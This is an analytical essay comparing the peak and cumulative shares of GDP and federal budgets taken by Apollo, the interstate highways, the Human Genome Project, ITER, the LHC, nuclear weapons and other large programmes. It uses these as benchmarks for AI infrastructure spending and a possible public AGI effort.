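NASA's shares of GDP and federal outlays both stayed above half their peaks for seven fiscal years, from 1963 through 1969. Apollo's own share of GDP was also above half its peak for seven years, but its share of outlays was above half its peak for six, falling just short in 1969. The Manhattan Project stayed above half its peak share for only two years.

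The decline looks much gentler in then-year dollars than as a share of GDP. NASA's outlays in 1973 were 56 percent of the 1966 amount, but its share of GDP had fallen to about a third of its peak because nominal GDP had grown by 73 percent. Between 1966 and 1968, the decline was steepest as a share of federal outlays, which fell by 40 percent, compared with 31 percent for NASA's share of GDP and 20 percent for its outlays. Other federal spending was rising quickly, and military outlays alone grew by 42 percent in those two years.

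Apollo's annual shares of GDP from 1960 to 1973 add up to 3.2 percent of one year's GDP. Dreier's GDP adjustment implies 3.1 percent, and the small difference probably comes from using the GDP of fiscal instead of calendar years. Direct costs alone come to 2.6 percent, the whole lunar effort to 3.6 percent and all of NASA to 5.7 percent. Even by the narrowest definition, Apollo's total share was more than twice the Manhattan Project's, which was about 1 percent, although the two programs had similar peak annual shares.

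Apollo's spending was also concentrated in the seven years from 1963 to 1969, which account for 82 percent of its cumulative share, an average of 0.38 percent of GDP a year. NASA had committed 89 percent of the cumulative share by the end of fiscal 1969 on June 30, less than three weeks before the first landing.

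## What share did the interstate highways take?

Interstate highway construction probably took about 0.5 percent of US GDP at its peak in the 1960s, close to Apollo's share. But construction went on for decades, and its cumulative share was roughly 9 to 11 percent of one year's GDP, about three times Apollo's. Published figures for the yearly share range from about 0.1 percent to 2 percent. The highest almost certainly include spending on other roads, because they are too large for interstate construction alone.

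### What the network cost

The states built the almost 43,000 miles of interstate highways to federal standards. The federal government paid about nine tenths of the cost, using fuel taxes set aside for roads. Between 1958 and 1991 it sent Congress a series of estimates of the whole system's cost, including stretches already finished, in dollars not adjusted for inflation. The table shows selected estimates from the Federal Highway Administration's *Cost of the Interstate System*.

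| Year of estimate | Total cost, $ billion | Federal part, $ billion | Federal part, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 37.6 | 34.0 | 90 |
| 1965 | 46.8 | 42.0 | 90 |
| 1972 | 76.3 | 68.3 | 89 |
| 1981 | 133.9 | 119.7 | 89 |
| 1981, revised | 119.0 | 106.2 | 89 |
| 1991 | 128.9 | 114.3 | 89 |

The 1991 estimate was the last, because Congress that year passed what it declared to be the final authorizations for building the system. The estimate leaves $14.6 billion of the cost to the states.

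The estimate fell by $14.9 billion, or 11 percent, within 1981 because Congress redefined what counted as completing the system, not because roads became cheaper. A goal such as a Moon landing or a working bomb is much harder to redefine in this way.

Congress had a far lower number in mind when it approved the program. In March 1955 the Bureau of Public Roads, the Highway Administration's predecessor, published a report on the country's highway needs for the next thirty years. Its interstate estimate became the one that everybody used in the debates of 1955 and 1956, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Target*. General Lucius Clay, whom President Eisenhower had asked for a financing plan, added $4 billion for extra routes in and around cities, though he noted that even this would not meet all the needs of that kind. This brought the total to $27.2 billion. Congress then looked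 for a way to pay for a $27 billion program over ten years, "having lost sight of the limitations of the estimate", as the Federal Highway Administration puts it. The final estimate is 4.7 times Clay's total.

### The figures of 1.6 and 2 percent

The most prominent recent estimate is that interstate highway construction took about 1.6 percent of GDP a year from 1956 to 1973. It comes from a March 2026 draft of *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), which compares projected spending on data centers with four earlier American investment booms. Some of the historical averages had changed in the revised version for a Brookings conference that September, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

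| Investment boom | March 2026 draft, % of GDP a year | September 2026 version, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.4 (1865–1890) | 2.24 (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1 (1905–1925) | – |
| Interstate highways | 1.6 (1956–1973) | – |
| Telecommunications and fiber | 0.8 (1996–2003) | 1.10 (1996–2003) |

(EconoTimes reported new averages only for railroads and telecommunications.)

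The telecommunications average rose by more than a third even though it covers the same years, so the change must come from different data or a different definition of what counts. In an October interview reported by EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh said that the historical figures were calculated on different bases, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The September version still ranks its AI projection above the highway boom, and that ranking holds whether the highway figure is 1.6 percent or 0.5 percent.

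The March draft gives no source or definition for the 1.6 percent, and the figure can't be correct as labeled. US GDP from 1956 to 1973 added up to about $14 trillion, and 1.6 percent of that is roughly $220 billion, but the whole interstate system, including everything built after 1973, cost $128.9 billion.

The 1972 estimate gives a tighter limit. Federal officials then expected the entire system to cost $76.3 billion, and much of it was still unbuilt. Even if the states had spent the full amount by the end of 1973, spending would have averaged about 0.55 percent of GDP a year, a third of the published figure.

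*Just how much are we spending on AI?*, by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, lists an even higher share for the interstates, 2.0 percent of GDP in 1964, or $142 billion in 2025 dollars. The two figures are consistent, since 2 percent of GDP in 1964 was about $13.7 billion and consumer prices have risen about tenfold since then. But they don't match the cost of the roads. The official estimate in 1965 for the complete system was $46.8 billion, so at that rate the states could have built all of it in about three and a half years.

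Both numbers are also larger than all federal nondefense investment in physical assets. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2021) calculated from Congressional Budget Office data that this investment peaked at 1.1 percent of GDP in the 1960s and 1970s. That total includes dams, airports and other assets as well as roads. Federal highway aid must therefore have been below 1.1 percent, and the interstates' part smaller still, since the aid also went to ordinary main roads and rural roads.

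Road spending by all levels of government is a better match, and no narrower measure seems large enough. States, counties and cities maintain most American roads and pay for most of the work themselves. The Congressional Budget Office found that combined federal, state and local spending on transport and water infrastructure has stayed near 2.4 percent of GDP since 1956, according to Streetsblog USA's *The State of American Infrastructure Spending in Four Charts* (2015). Highways could plausibly have made up 1.6 or 2 percentage points of that in the peak years of road building.

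| What the figure covers | % of GDP | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate construction, federal and state money | about 0.5 | Peak, 1960s (estimated below) |
| All federal nondefense investment in physical assets | 1.1 | Peak, 1960s and 1970s |
| "Interstate highway system", Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft | 1.6 | Average, 1956–1973 |
| "Interstate Highways", Tunguz | 2.0 | 1964 |
| All public spending on transport and water infrastructure | 2.4 | Typical level since 1956 |

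The wider measure has some merit in Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison. An average for railroads covers the lines of many companies, so the closest equivalent for roads would be all spending on road construction. But comparing the 1.6 percent with Apollo is misleading. It makes the interstates appear to have taken three or four times as much of the economy each year as the Moon program, when the two took about the same share at their peaks.

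### From one total to yearly shares

The official estimates give the total cost but not when the states paid it. Timing affects the share of GDP even more than it did for Apollo, because nominal GDP grew thirteenfold between fiscal 1957 and fiscal 1991. The full $128.9 billion is 28 percent of GDP in fiscal 1957 and 2.1 percent in fiscal 1991.

We can try several spending patterns that each total $128.9 billion over the 35 fiscal years and see which fit what we know about the roads.

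| Assumed pattern, fiscal 1957–1991 | Spent by mid-1973, $ billion | Share of GDP in 1966, % | Average yearly share, % | Cumulative share, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dollars every year | 63 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 11.2 |
| Dollars rising by 3% a year | 46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 8.9 |
| The same share of GDP every year | 22 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5.8 |

The bottom row is hard to believe because it implies that the states had spent only $22 billion by the middle of 1973. That is less than 30 percent of what officials then thought the whole system would cost, although most of the mileage was already open to traffic. The other two rows are at least consistent with the 1972 estimate. In those rows, the cumulative share is about 9 to 11 percent of one year's GDP, and the average is 0.25 to 0.32 percent a year.

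Some of the spending came after 1991, which lowers these numbers a little. Spreading the total in equal annual amounts over 40 years instead of 35 would cut the cumulative share from 11.2 percent to about 10 percent.

The peak-year share is less certain because smooth spending patterns leave out spikes. On the two believable rows, interstate spending averaged between 0.35 and 0.47 percent of GDP from fiscal 1957 through fiscal 1973. The peak must have been above that average, and construction took time to get going, so a fair estimate for the peak is about 0.5 percent, give or take 0.1 percentage points. Brooks and Liscow (2019) digitized interstate spending records for *Infrastructure Costs*, and a year-by-year calculation from records like those would show which year was highest.

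The highways' share of the federal budget should count only federal money, which was nine tenths of the 0.5 percent of GDP spent on them, or about 0.45 percent of GDP. In the mid-1960s, federal outlays were around 17 percent of GDP, so the highways took about 2.6 percent of the budget. That is again close to Apollo, which took 2.7 percent in its highest year.

The federal money for the interstates came from a trust fund. The older budget totals, which made NASA's share look higher, exclude that money, so they can't be used as the denominator for the interstates' share.

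These calculations also explain the low end of the published range. Average spending over the 35 years was $3.7 billion a year, which was nearly 0.5 percent of GDP in 1966 but only 0.1 percent in 1983 and 0.06 percent in 1991. So 0.1 percent is about right for the 1980s, when the states were finishing the last and most awkward pieces of the interstates, but not for the 1960s.

### An overrun that went into extra years

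The interstates' final cost in dollars was nearly five times the sum that Congress had debated, but their cumulative share of GDP was only roughly double the planned share. Spending the planned $27.2 billion evenly over the ten fiscal years from 1957 would have taken a little under 0.5 percent of GDP a year and 4.8 percent in total. The actual program reached about the same yearly share at its peak.

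So the program never took a much larger share of GDP in any one year than its supporters had proposed, but it lasted more than three times as long. Much of the growth in its dollar cost was inflation, and much of the spending came late, when a dollar was a far smaller fraction of GDP.

Inflation doesn't explain all of it. Brooks and Liscow found that spending per mile, adjusted for inflation, more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. The increase is striking because the highways changed so little, and practice might have been expected to make them cheaper to build. The total mileage was fixed, federal standards applied everywhere, and the states mostly decided on design details and how to carry out the work.

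### A known technology that was useful from the first stretch

When Congress approved the interstates in 1956, engineers already knew how to build them. The Richmond Fed's *When Interstates Paved the Way* recounts that Washington began helping the states pay for roads during the First World War, though only five projects and 17.6 miles were finished by the war's end. After four decades of federal-aid road building, the government didn't need to pay for several rival methods at once, as General Groves had done with uranium. But the planners got the price wrong. For a public AGI program, both the method and the price would be uncertain, so the interstates are a weak precedent for estimating its cost, however good their records are.

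The federal government paid 89 percent of the interstate program's cost, and the states paid 11 percent. Both parts count toward the program's share of GDP, but only the federal part competed for federal money and counts toward its share of the federal budget. The Manhattan Project and Apollo had almost no state funding, so the same spending figures can be used for both ratios.

The interstates also became useful section by section, since a finished bypass carries traffic even if the next section is ten years away. Drivers were using the early stretches while the states were still spending most of the money, whereas the bomb and the Moon landing came only after most of their budgets had been spent. It would therefore be misleading to read a cumulative share of 10 percent of GDP as the amount that Americans were once willing to stake on a single uncertain result.

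## What shares did the Human Genome Project, ITER and the LHC take?

Apollo and the interstate highways each took about half a percent of US GDP at their peaks. The Human Genome Project, ITER and the Large Hadron Collider took thousandths of a percent. For ITER and the LHC, the share also depends heavily on whose GDP is used, because many governments pay for them.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project worked out the order of the roughly 3 billion chemical "letters" in human DNA. Laboratories in six countries did the sequencing, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Department of Energy paid for the American part.

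The US Department of Energy's *Budget* page lists both agencies' funding for every fiscal year from 1988 to 2003. The table shows selected years, with shares calculated from each fiscal year's GDP and federal outlays.

| Fiscal year | Energy Department, $ million | NIH, $ million | Total, $ million | % of GDP | % of federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 27 | 60 | 87 | 0.0015 | 0.007 |
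| 1995 | 69 | 154 | 223 | 0.0029 | 0.015 |
| 2000 | 89 | 272 | 361 | 0.0036 | 0.020 |
| 2002 | 90 | 347 | 437 | 0.0040 | 0.022 |
| 2003 | 64 | 373 | 437 | 0.0039 | 0.020 |

Spending in dollars was highest in 2003, but only slightly above 2002. The department lists a total of $434.3 million for 2002, but its entries for the two agencies add up to $436.8 million, within $0.2 million of the 2003 figure. As a share of GDP or the federal budget, spending peaked in 2002.

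The Human Genome Project's peak share was 0.004 percent of GDP, about 120 times smaller than Apollo's 0.48 percent. Its cumulative share from 1990 to 2003 was 0.042 percent of one year's GDP, about 75 times smaller than Apollo's. The second ratio is lower because the genome project's funding grew almost every year until the work was done, without a spike, so its peak year was only a third above its average year.

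### The planned $3 billion and the price of the sequence

Congress was told at the outset that the Human Genome Project would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. It finished in April 2003 and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the announcement by the National Human Genome Research Institute, the part of NIH that led the work.

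The agencies' yearly funding adds up to $3.7 billion in then-year dollars from 1990 to 2003. That is about a quarter more than the planned $3 billion, but most of the difference is inflation rather than overspending. Adjusting for consumer prices lowers the total only to about $3.1 billion in 1991 dollars, so the announced $2.7 billion probably either uses a steeper index for research costs or leaves out some of fiscal 2003, which was only half over when the project ended.

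Less than half of this money went toward reading human DNA. NHGRI estimates that the first human sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion worldwide. The draft, which laboratories produced in fifteen months from April 1999, cost about $300 million, and finishing it cost about $150 million more. Earlier sequencing of small regions added perhaps tens of millions. The largest uncertainty is the cost of mapping the chromosomes, which researchers had to do first so that they could put the sequenced pieces in order. NHGRI estimates that this cost at least tens of millions of dollars and probably hundreds of millions.

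NIH paid 50 to 60 percent of the cost of the draft, or $150 million to $180 million. That is less than 5 percent of what the two American agencies spent over the whole project. The rest of their money went to maps, better sequencing machines, software, the genomes of yeast, worms, flies and mice, and research on ethics and law. Each agency set aside 3 to 5 percent of its genome budget for the ethics and law research.

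Some of that spending made the sequence so cheap. The planners wanted a finished letter to cost less than 25 cents, and by late 2002 the laboratories had got it below 9 cents. NHGRI estimated that a second human genome of the same kind would have cost about $50 million in 2003. The project's share of GDP should therefore be based on the full $3.7 billion that the US government spent to reach all of the project's goals, not just the sequencing cost. The $3.7 billion leaves out what Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China spent, so it should be divided by US GDP only.

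### ITER's schedule and its missing total

ITER will use magnets to hold hydrogen at more than 150 million degrees, hot enough for its nuclei to fuse and release energy. Its designers aim to get 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but the reactor will not generate electricity.

The first plans for ITER called for construction to finish in 2016 and experiments to start in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). The current schedule, Baseline 2024, puts full operation in 2039. An earlier phase of research should begin in 2034, and World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* gives 2035 as the date for fusing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The members' governing council was still working to this baseline in June 2026, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026). In July 2026, workers installed the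 sixth of the nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

ITER's cost is much harder to establish. In 2024, the ITER Organization, which assembles and will run the machine, announced that the new schedule would add about $5.2 billion, but a Congressional Research Service report gives two different accounts of the total. In one, the cost started at $10 billion and rose by $5.2 billion twice, to $20.4 billion. In the other, the estimate was $18 billion in 2006 and $27 billion in 2014, both in 2023 dollars, and a further $5.4 billion brings it to about $32 billion.

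Europe pays five elevenths of ITER's construction, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States pay one eleventh each. They contribute mostly magnets, vessels, buildings and other components, which each member orders from its own industry. Components make up more than 80 percent of the price, according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*, and ITER officials say that this makes a precise overall figure impossible.

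The credit system hides the costs further. *Final Accounts 2025* (2026), from Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that supplies Europe's contribution, explains that the members agreed on a value for each package of parts. A member earns that value in credit as it reaches set milestones, whatever it actually paid. If a magnet costs twice as much as expected, the member that makes it bears the extra cost but earns the same credit. The total credit therefore measures how much of the agreed work is done rather than what it cost.

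The best available estimate of ITER's total construction cost comes from scaling up Europe's share, which is five elevenths of the reactor. Fusion for Energy expects that share to cost €23.3 billion in 2025 prices, and had paid €12.0 billion of it by the end of 2025. At the same rate, the whole reactor would cost about €51 billion, or $58 billion at 2025 exchange rates. The true total is probably lower, because this estimate uses European prices and includes some of the agency's own running costs.

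There are two other figures for Europe. The agency's full bill is €27.6 billion, which also covers some years of operation and joint fusion work with Japan and Spain. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion in October 2025. They probably used the agency's previous estimate, since the agency raised its figure during 2025 by about €0.9 billion in 2008 prices, or €1.3 billion in 2025 prices.

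### $65 billion or $22 billion?

In April 2018, Paul Dabbar, the US Energy Department's undersecretary for science, told a Senate subcommittee that ITER would cost $65 billion to build. Bernard Bigot, the ITER Organization's director general, rejected that estimate. According to Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project* (2018), the department had scaled up the expected American contribution to reach its figure, while Bigot stood by the $22 billion he had given a House hearing in 2016.

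The department started from $6.4 billion, the high end of the range for the American contribution. If that were a one-eleventh share, the total would be $70 billion, so the department must have rounded or adjusted something to reach $65 billion. The United States normally adds a contingency of nearly 50 percent, while South Korea, China and Japan add none. If the $6.4 billion included a full contingency, removing it would bring $65 billion down to about $43 billion, which would explain half of the gap.

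Europe's estimate at the time was €11.7 billion with a 10 percent contingency, which scales up to about €25.6 billion for the whole reactor. Bigot argued that this was too high because manufacturing costs were 15 to 20 percent lower in India, China, South Korea and Russia, which together contribute 36 percent of the project. But that correction lowers the total by only 5 to 7 percent, to about €24 billion, or $30 billion at the exchange rate of the time, still well above the $22 billion he was defending.

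Later estimates have been more favorable to the department's claim. Scaling Europe's current figure up to the whole project and converting it to 2018 prices gives about €40 billion, or nearly $50 billion at the 2018 exchange rate. That is between the two claims and somewhat closer to Dabbar's. The 2024 baseline changed the design as well as the schedule, so some of the increase is for work that neither side included in its 2018 figure. The United States now expects to spend $6.5 billion in 2023 dollars, compared with the equivalent of $2.1 billion to $3.2 billion in the Energy Department's first estimate in 2008.

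ITER's most expensive year is probably still to come. Europe paid its agency about €0.78 billion in 2025 and still has €11.4 billion of construction to pay for. That averages €1.3 billion a year if the payments end in 2034, or €0.8 billion a year if they run to 2039. In the United States, Congress provided $242 million in each fiscal year from 2020 to 2023. The Research Service's table shows a peak of $280 million in 2020 only because it converts the amounts to 2023 dollars. The $242 million was about 0.0011 percent of GDP in 2020, less than 1/400 of Apollo's peak share.

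### The LHC: a machine, its detectors and a laboratory

The LHC is a ring of superconducting magnets that collides beams of protons at nearly the speed of light. In 2012, physicists at CERN used these collisions to discover the Higgs boson, the particle linked to the origin of mass.

CERN's breakdown of its own construction costs, from around the LHC's 2008 start-up, totals 6.03 billion Swiss francs, or about $4.5 billion at the exchange rates of the construction years.

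| CERN's spending on the LHC, billion Swiss francs | Staff | Materials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and its underground areas | 0.92 | 3.68 | 4.60 |
| CERN's part of the detectors | 0.78 | 0.31 | 1.09 |
| Upgrades to the accelerators that feed it | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| CERN's part of the computing | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Total | 1.88 | 4.15 | 6.03 |

The detectors, some of them at least six stories tall, record what comes out of the collisions. Large groups of universities and institutes built them with money from their own governments, and CERN doesn't own them the way it owns the machine. Materials for the four main detectors cost about 1.2 billion francs, of which CERN paid roughly a quarter. With the outside money included, the LHC cost about 7 billion francs, still not counting the salaries of university physicists. The United States, which is not a member of CERN, gave $531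 million, more of it for the detectors than for the machine.

The total also excludes the cost of the tunnel, which CERN had dug in the 1980s for an earlier collider. Building the LHC without an existing tunnel would have cost considerably more.

CERN's running costs are also separate. Its budget was a little over a billion francs a year during construction, and covers staff, electricity, older accelerators and many experiments unrelated to the LHC. Ten years of that budget is about twice what the LHC cost to build. Some press accounts put the cost of the LHC above $10 billion, which is possible only by counting years of operation. The LHC's total could arguably include its own electricity and upkeep, but it shouldn't include the rest of CERN, just as Apollo's total doesn't include NASA's other programs.

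Under its founding convention, CERN sets each member state's share of the budget in proportion to the country's average net national income over several recent years. (Net national income is roughly GDP minus the wear on buildings and machines, adjusted for income that crosses borders.) Germany pays about a fifth of the total and Bulgaria well under 1 percent, but every member contributes nearly the same fraction of its economy. The members' combined GDP is therefore the natural denominator for CERN's spending.

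Spending on the LHC probably peaked in 2005 or 2006, when factories were delivering most of the main magnets. The peak was at least the 1996 to 2008 construction average of 0.46 billion francs a year, and it could hardly have exceeded CERN's whole annual budget of about 1.2 billion. The twenty member states had a combined GDP of about 18 trillion francs in 2005, so the peak share was between 0.003 and 0.007 percent. The middle of that range, 0.005 percent, is about one-hundredth of Apollo's peak share. The LHC's cumulative share was about 0.04 percent of one year's GDP, which is about one-eightieth of Apollo's and almost the same as the Human Genome Project's.

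### Which economy to divide by

For a shared project, the numerator and the denominator should cover the same payers. The American part of ITER's cost is about 0.02 percent of US GDP. Dividing the whole cost by US GDP gives 0.19 percent, but that figure includes what the other members pay.

Several denominators are still legitimate. World GDP shows how much of humanity's output goes to a project. The members' combined GDP shows how much the participating countries are giving up, and is the closest equivalent to Apollo's share of US GDP. One payer's budget shows what a particular legislature has to vote for. The table uses each of these for ITER in 2025. Nobody publishes the members' total spending, so the table estimates it by multiplying Europe's payment by 11/5. The same method would put the American contribution at about $175 million. Congress provided $200 million for fiscal 2025, according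 to the US Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, so the estimate seems sound enough for this purpose.

| ITER spending in 2025 | Divided by | Share, % |
|---|---|---|
| All members, about $1.9 billion | World GDP, about $117 trillion | 0.0016 |
| All members, about $1.9 billion | Members' combined GDP, about $84 trillion | 0.0023 |
| Europe, €0.78 billion | EU GDP, about €18.7 trillion | 0.004 |
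| EU budget only, €0.64 billion | Payments from the EU budget, about €155 billion | 0.41 |
| United States, $0.20 billion | Federal outlays, $7.01 trillion | 0.003 |

ITER's share of world GDP is similar to its share of its members' GDP because the members produce about 70 percent of the world's output. The LHC's share would be three times as large if measured against its members' GDP instead of the world's, because its members produced less than a third of world output in 2005.

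ITER's share of its members' combined GDP in 2025 was about 200 times smaller than Apollo's share of US GDP at its peak. ITER's entire construction is estimated to cost $58 billion, or about 0.07 percent of one year's combined GDP. That is roughly 45 times smaller than Apollo's cumulative share, but larger than the cumulative share of either the genome project or the LHC.

ITER took about 140 times as large a share of the EU's budget as of the US government's. As a share of GDP, Europe's contribution was only about five times as large as America's. The rest of the difference arises because the EU's budget is less than 1 percent of European GDP, while US federal outlays are about 23 percent of American GDP. The EU's members fund health, pensions, schools and armies from their national budgets, and their national and local governments together spend nearly half of European GDP. Europe's ITER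 payments were about 0.008 percent of all that public spending.

So the gap between the 0.41 percent and Apollo's 2.7 percent of federal outlays doesn't mean that Europe is making an effort a sixth as large. ITER is still a serious matter in Brussels, because the EU set aside €5.6 billion for it in its 2021 to 2027 budget. That is nearly half a percent of the total, enough to be noticed by officials who need money for something else. In the United States, ITER takes a negligible share of the federal budget, but it took a quarter of the Energy Department's fusion budget in fiscal 2025, a share that matters to fusion researchers.

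A combined share can also hide how unevenly the cost is divided relative to members' economies. CERN bases its members' payments on national income, so the average describes each country fairly well. ITER's six smaller partners agreed to pay equal parts, although the US economy is about seven times as large as India's and sixteen times as large as South Korea's. Each part is an eleventh of ITER's spending, which in 2025 was about 0.0006 percent of American GDP, 0.004 percent of India's and 0.009 percent of South Korea's. Even the South Korean share is only about a fiftieth of Apollo's peak share of US GDP.

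## How do the projects compare on one scale, and does the choice of projects matter?

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the interstate highways each took between 0.4 and 0.5 percent of US GDP in their costliest years. They differed much more in share of the federal budget, total cost and duration.

The table uses one definition for all six projects. Costs include facilities and overhead as well as hardware, and the denominator is the combined GDP of the countries that paid. The peak is the year with the highest share. Parentheses give plausible ranges.

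| Project | Years | Peak share of GDP, % | Peak share of outlays, % | Cumulative share, % of one year's GDP | Years above half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | 0.39 (0.39–0.42) | 0.92 (0.9–1.0) | 1.0 (0.8–1.0) | 2 |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | 0.48 (0.38–0.55) | 2.7 (2.2–3.1) | 3.2 (2.6–3.6) | 7 |
| Interstate highways | 1957–1991 | 0.5 (0.4–0.6) | 2.6 (2.1–3.2) | 10 (9–11) | about 15 (10–19) |
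| Human Genome Project (US part) | 1990–2003 | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 13 |
| ITER | 2007–2034 or later | 0.002–0.004 | about 0.01 | up to 0.07 | probably 15 or more |
| Large Hadron Collider | 1996–2008 | 0.005 (0.003–0.007) | about 0.01 | 0.04 | 6–13 |

Apollo's ranges run from direct costs alone to the cost of the whole lunar effort. The interstates' ranges reflect the lack of a yearly series, and ITER's depend on how quickly its members pay the remaining bills. For ITER and the LHC, the outlays column uses all public spending in the paying countries. A narrower denominator would make those two shares a few times larger, but still tiny.

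Dividing the cumulative share by the peak share gives the number of years a project would have lasted if it had spent at its peak rate throughout. The result is 2.6 years for the Manhattan Project and 6.7 for Apollo, close to the 2 and 7 years in the last column. CERN's published accounts give only totals for the LHC, so its 6 to 13 years come from this division.

### How the ranking changes

The ranges for the three largest peaks overlap, so ranking those projects by peak share of GDP means little. Apollo and the interstates took nearly three times as large a share of federal outlays as the Manhattan Project, because the federal budget was so large during the war. CBS News' *Apollo 11* correctly reports that NASA took a bigger share of the budget in 1966 than the Manhattan Project ever did. NASA's share of the budget was almost five times as large, but its share of GDP was only about twice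 as large.

The cumulative shares of the interstates, Apollo and the Manhattan Project are roughly in the ratio 10 to 3 to 1. ITER may turn out to have the lowest peak of the six, but it has the largest cumulative share of the three science projects. The Human Genome Project ranks near the top for duration because its funding stayed above half its peak for almost the whole project.

Published comparisons often mix these columns. Tunguz lists the Manhattan Project at 0.9 percent of GDP in 1945 and Apollo at 0.7 percent in 1966. The Manhattan Project figure is close to the project's entire cost divided by 1945 GDP, and is more than twice its share in any year, while the Apollo figure is close to one year of spending by all of NASA. Comparing the two makes the Manhattan Project look like the larger effort.

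Averages can mislead in the other direction. The blogger poppastring, in *Private AI investment is on a GDP scale*, puts the interstates at about 0.1 percent of GDP a year and private AI investment at 0.4 percent, four times as much. The interstates' average was closer to 0.25 to 0.32 percent over 35 years, which cuts the ratio to about one and a half. Private AI investment, at 0.4 percent, is slightly below the interstates' peak.

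### A list of famous projects

People remember and cite these six projects mostly because they worked. Five did what their sponsors wanted, and the sixth, ITER, is unfinished. We can learn almost nothing from such a list about how often governments start a large project and then give up. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011) is unusual in including a failure alongside the famous projects. It discusses the Superconducting Super Collider, an American accelerator that Congress canceled in 1993 after its estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to $11.8 billion.

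Unfunded proposals are even easier to forget. The Congressional Research Service records that in June 2009 the House voted 256 to 172 against a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence". The plan had seven goals, from affordable alternative vehicles to a working fusion reactor. A count of Manhattan-style programs meant to show what Congress will pay for should include that rejection.

Famous projects also tend to be the ones with the money to move fast. Artemis, NASA's current program to return astronauts to the Moon, has much the same goal as Apollo but a more ordinary budget. Dreier expects it to cost about $105 billion by its first landing, against $290 billion for Apollo, both in 2025 dollars. The gap is wider as a share of the economy, since Artemis will have taken about 0.4 percent of one year's GDP by then, roughly a seventh of what Apollo had taken by July 1969. A reader who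 looked only at Apollo would greatly overestimate what the United States normally spends on getting to the Moon.

The list is also biased toward projects that have an end date and make a good story, such as the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the human genome. People usually call a program that runs for decades policy, or just part of the budget, even when it costs far more. Leaving such programs out makes governments look less persistent than they are.

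### Four programs that the usual list leaves out

Four other American programs make the comparison less dependent on famous successes, but they aren't a random sample either. A better test would follow every large program that Congress approved in some period, including the ones it later dropped.

| Program | Years | Peak share of GDP, % | Peak share of outlays, % | Cumulative share, % of one year's GDP | Years above half the peak |
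|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, all costs | 1950s only | 3–5 (decade average) | 17–28 (decade average) | 30–50 | most of the decade |
| Marshall Plan | 1948–1951 | 1.7 | 12 | 4.5–5 | 2–3 |
| Energy technology research | 1974–2008 | 0.1 | 0.5 | about 1.4 | 6 or more |
| Operation Warp Speed | 2020–2021 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1 |

**Nuclear weapons.** The US government never tried to track all of its spending on nuclear weapons. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz 1998) summarizes a four-year Brookings study that estimated the total at nearly $5.5 trillion from 1940 through 1996, in 1996 dollars, or about $98 billion a year. Brookings' *U.S. Government Historical Obligations by Function, 1940-1996* (1998) puts all federal obligations over those years at $51.6 trillion, so nuclear weapons accounted for almost 11 percent.

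Two rough estimates of nuclear weapons' share of GDP in the 1950s give similar answers. According to *Nuclear Reckoning*, in Issues in Science and Technology, nuclear weapons took about 29 percent of all military spending from 1940 to 1996. Leaving out the Second World War, which cost about $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars, raises that to about 35 percent. Defense took around 10 percent of GDP in the 1950s, so at that share nuclear weapons would have taken about 3.5 percent of GDP. The other estimate assumes that annual spending on nuclear weapons in the 1950s was near the long-run average of $98 billion. GDP in 1955 was about $2.1 trillion in 1996 dollars, which gives 4.7 percent.

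Both estimates may be low. In the 1950s the Army and other services gave nuclear weapons to many of their ordinary units. The study counted 15 percent of those units' cost for the whole period, although Schwartz suspected that the true figure for the 1950s and 1960s was much higher, perhaps close to 50 percent. Schwartz called this share the biggest unknown in the study.

Bombers, missiles, defenses and control systems took 86 percent of nuclear weapons spending. Designing, testing and building warheads cost an average of $3.64 billion a year during the Cold War, according to Brookings' *Expenditures for U.S. Nuclear Weapons Research, Development, Testing, and Production, 1948-1998* (1998). The plutonium, enriched uranium and tritium cost another $165 billion between 1948 and 1995. Together, the warheads and materials cost about $7 billion a year, or 7 percent of the average nuclear budget.

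Even that small part was comparable to the Manhattan Project. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the bomb plants, was spending more than $100 million a month, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. That was at least 0.34 percent of GDP and 1.8 percent of federal outlays, using the ratio for that year in the Office of Management and Budget's *Total Government Expenditures as Percentages of GDP*. Keith Glennan, one of the commissioners, complained of being "continuously at sea" about its budgets and spending.

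The government obligated still more for bomb materials in 1953, almost as much as it had spent on the entire Manhattan Project. That was about 0.9 percent of GDP if Schwartz was comparing amounts in 1996 dollars, or between 0.5 and 0.6 percent if he was using unadjusted dollars. The agency would have paid the bills over several years, so spending peaked lower.

Edward F. Wilson reports that Congress had appropriated $12.1 billion for atomic energy by June 1953. Subtracting the Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion leaves about $10 billion for the buildup in the six and a half years after the project ended. Hardly anyone cites this buildup as a precedent, though its funding equaled roughly 3 percent of one year's GDP, about the same share as Apollo's total.

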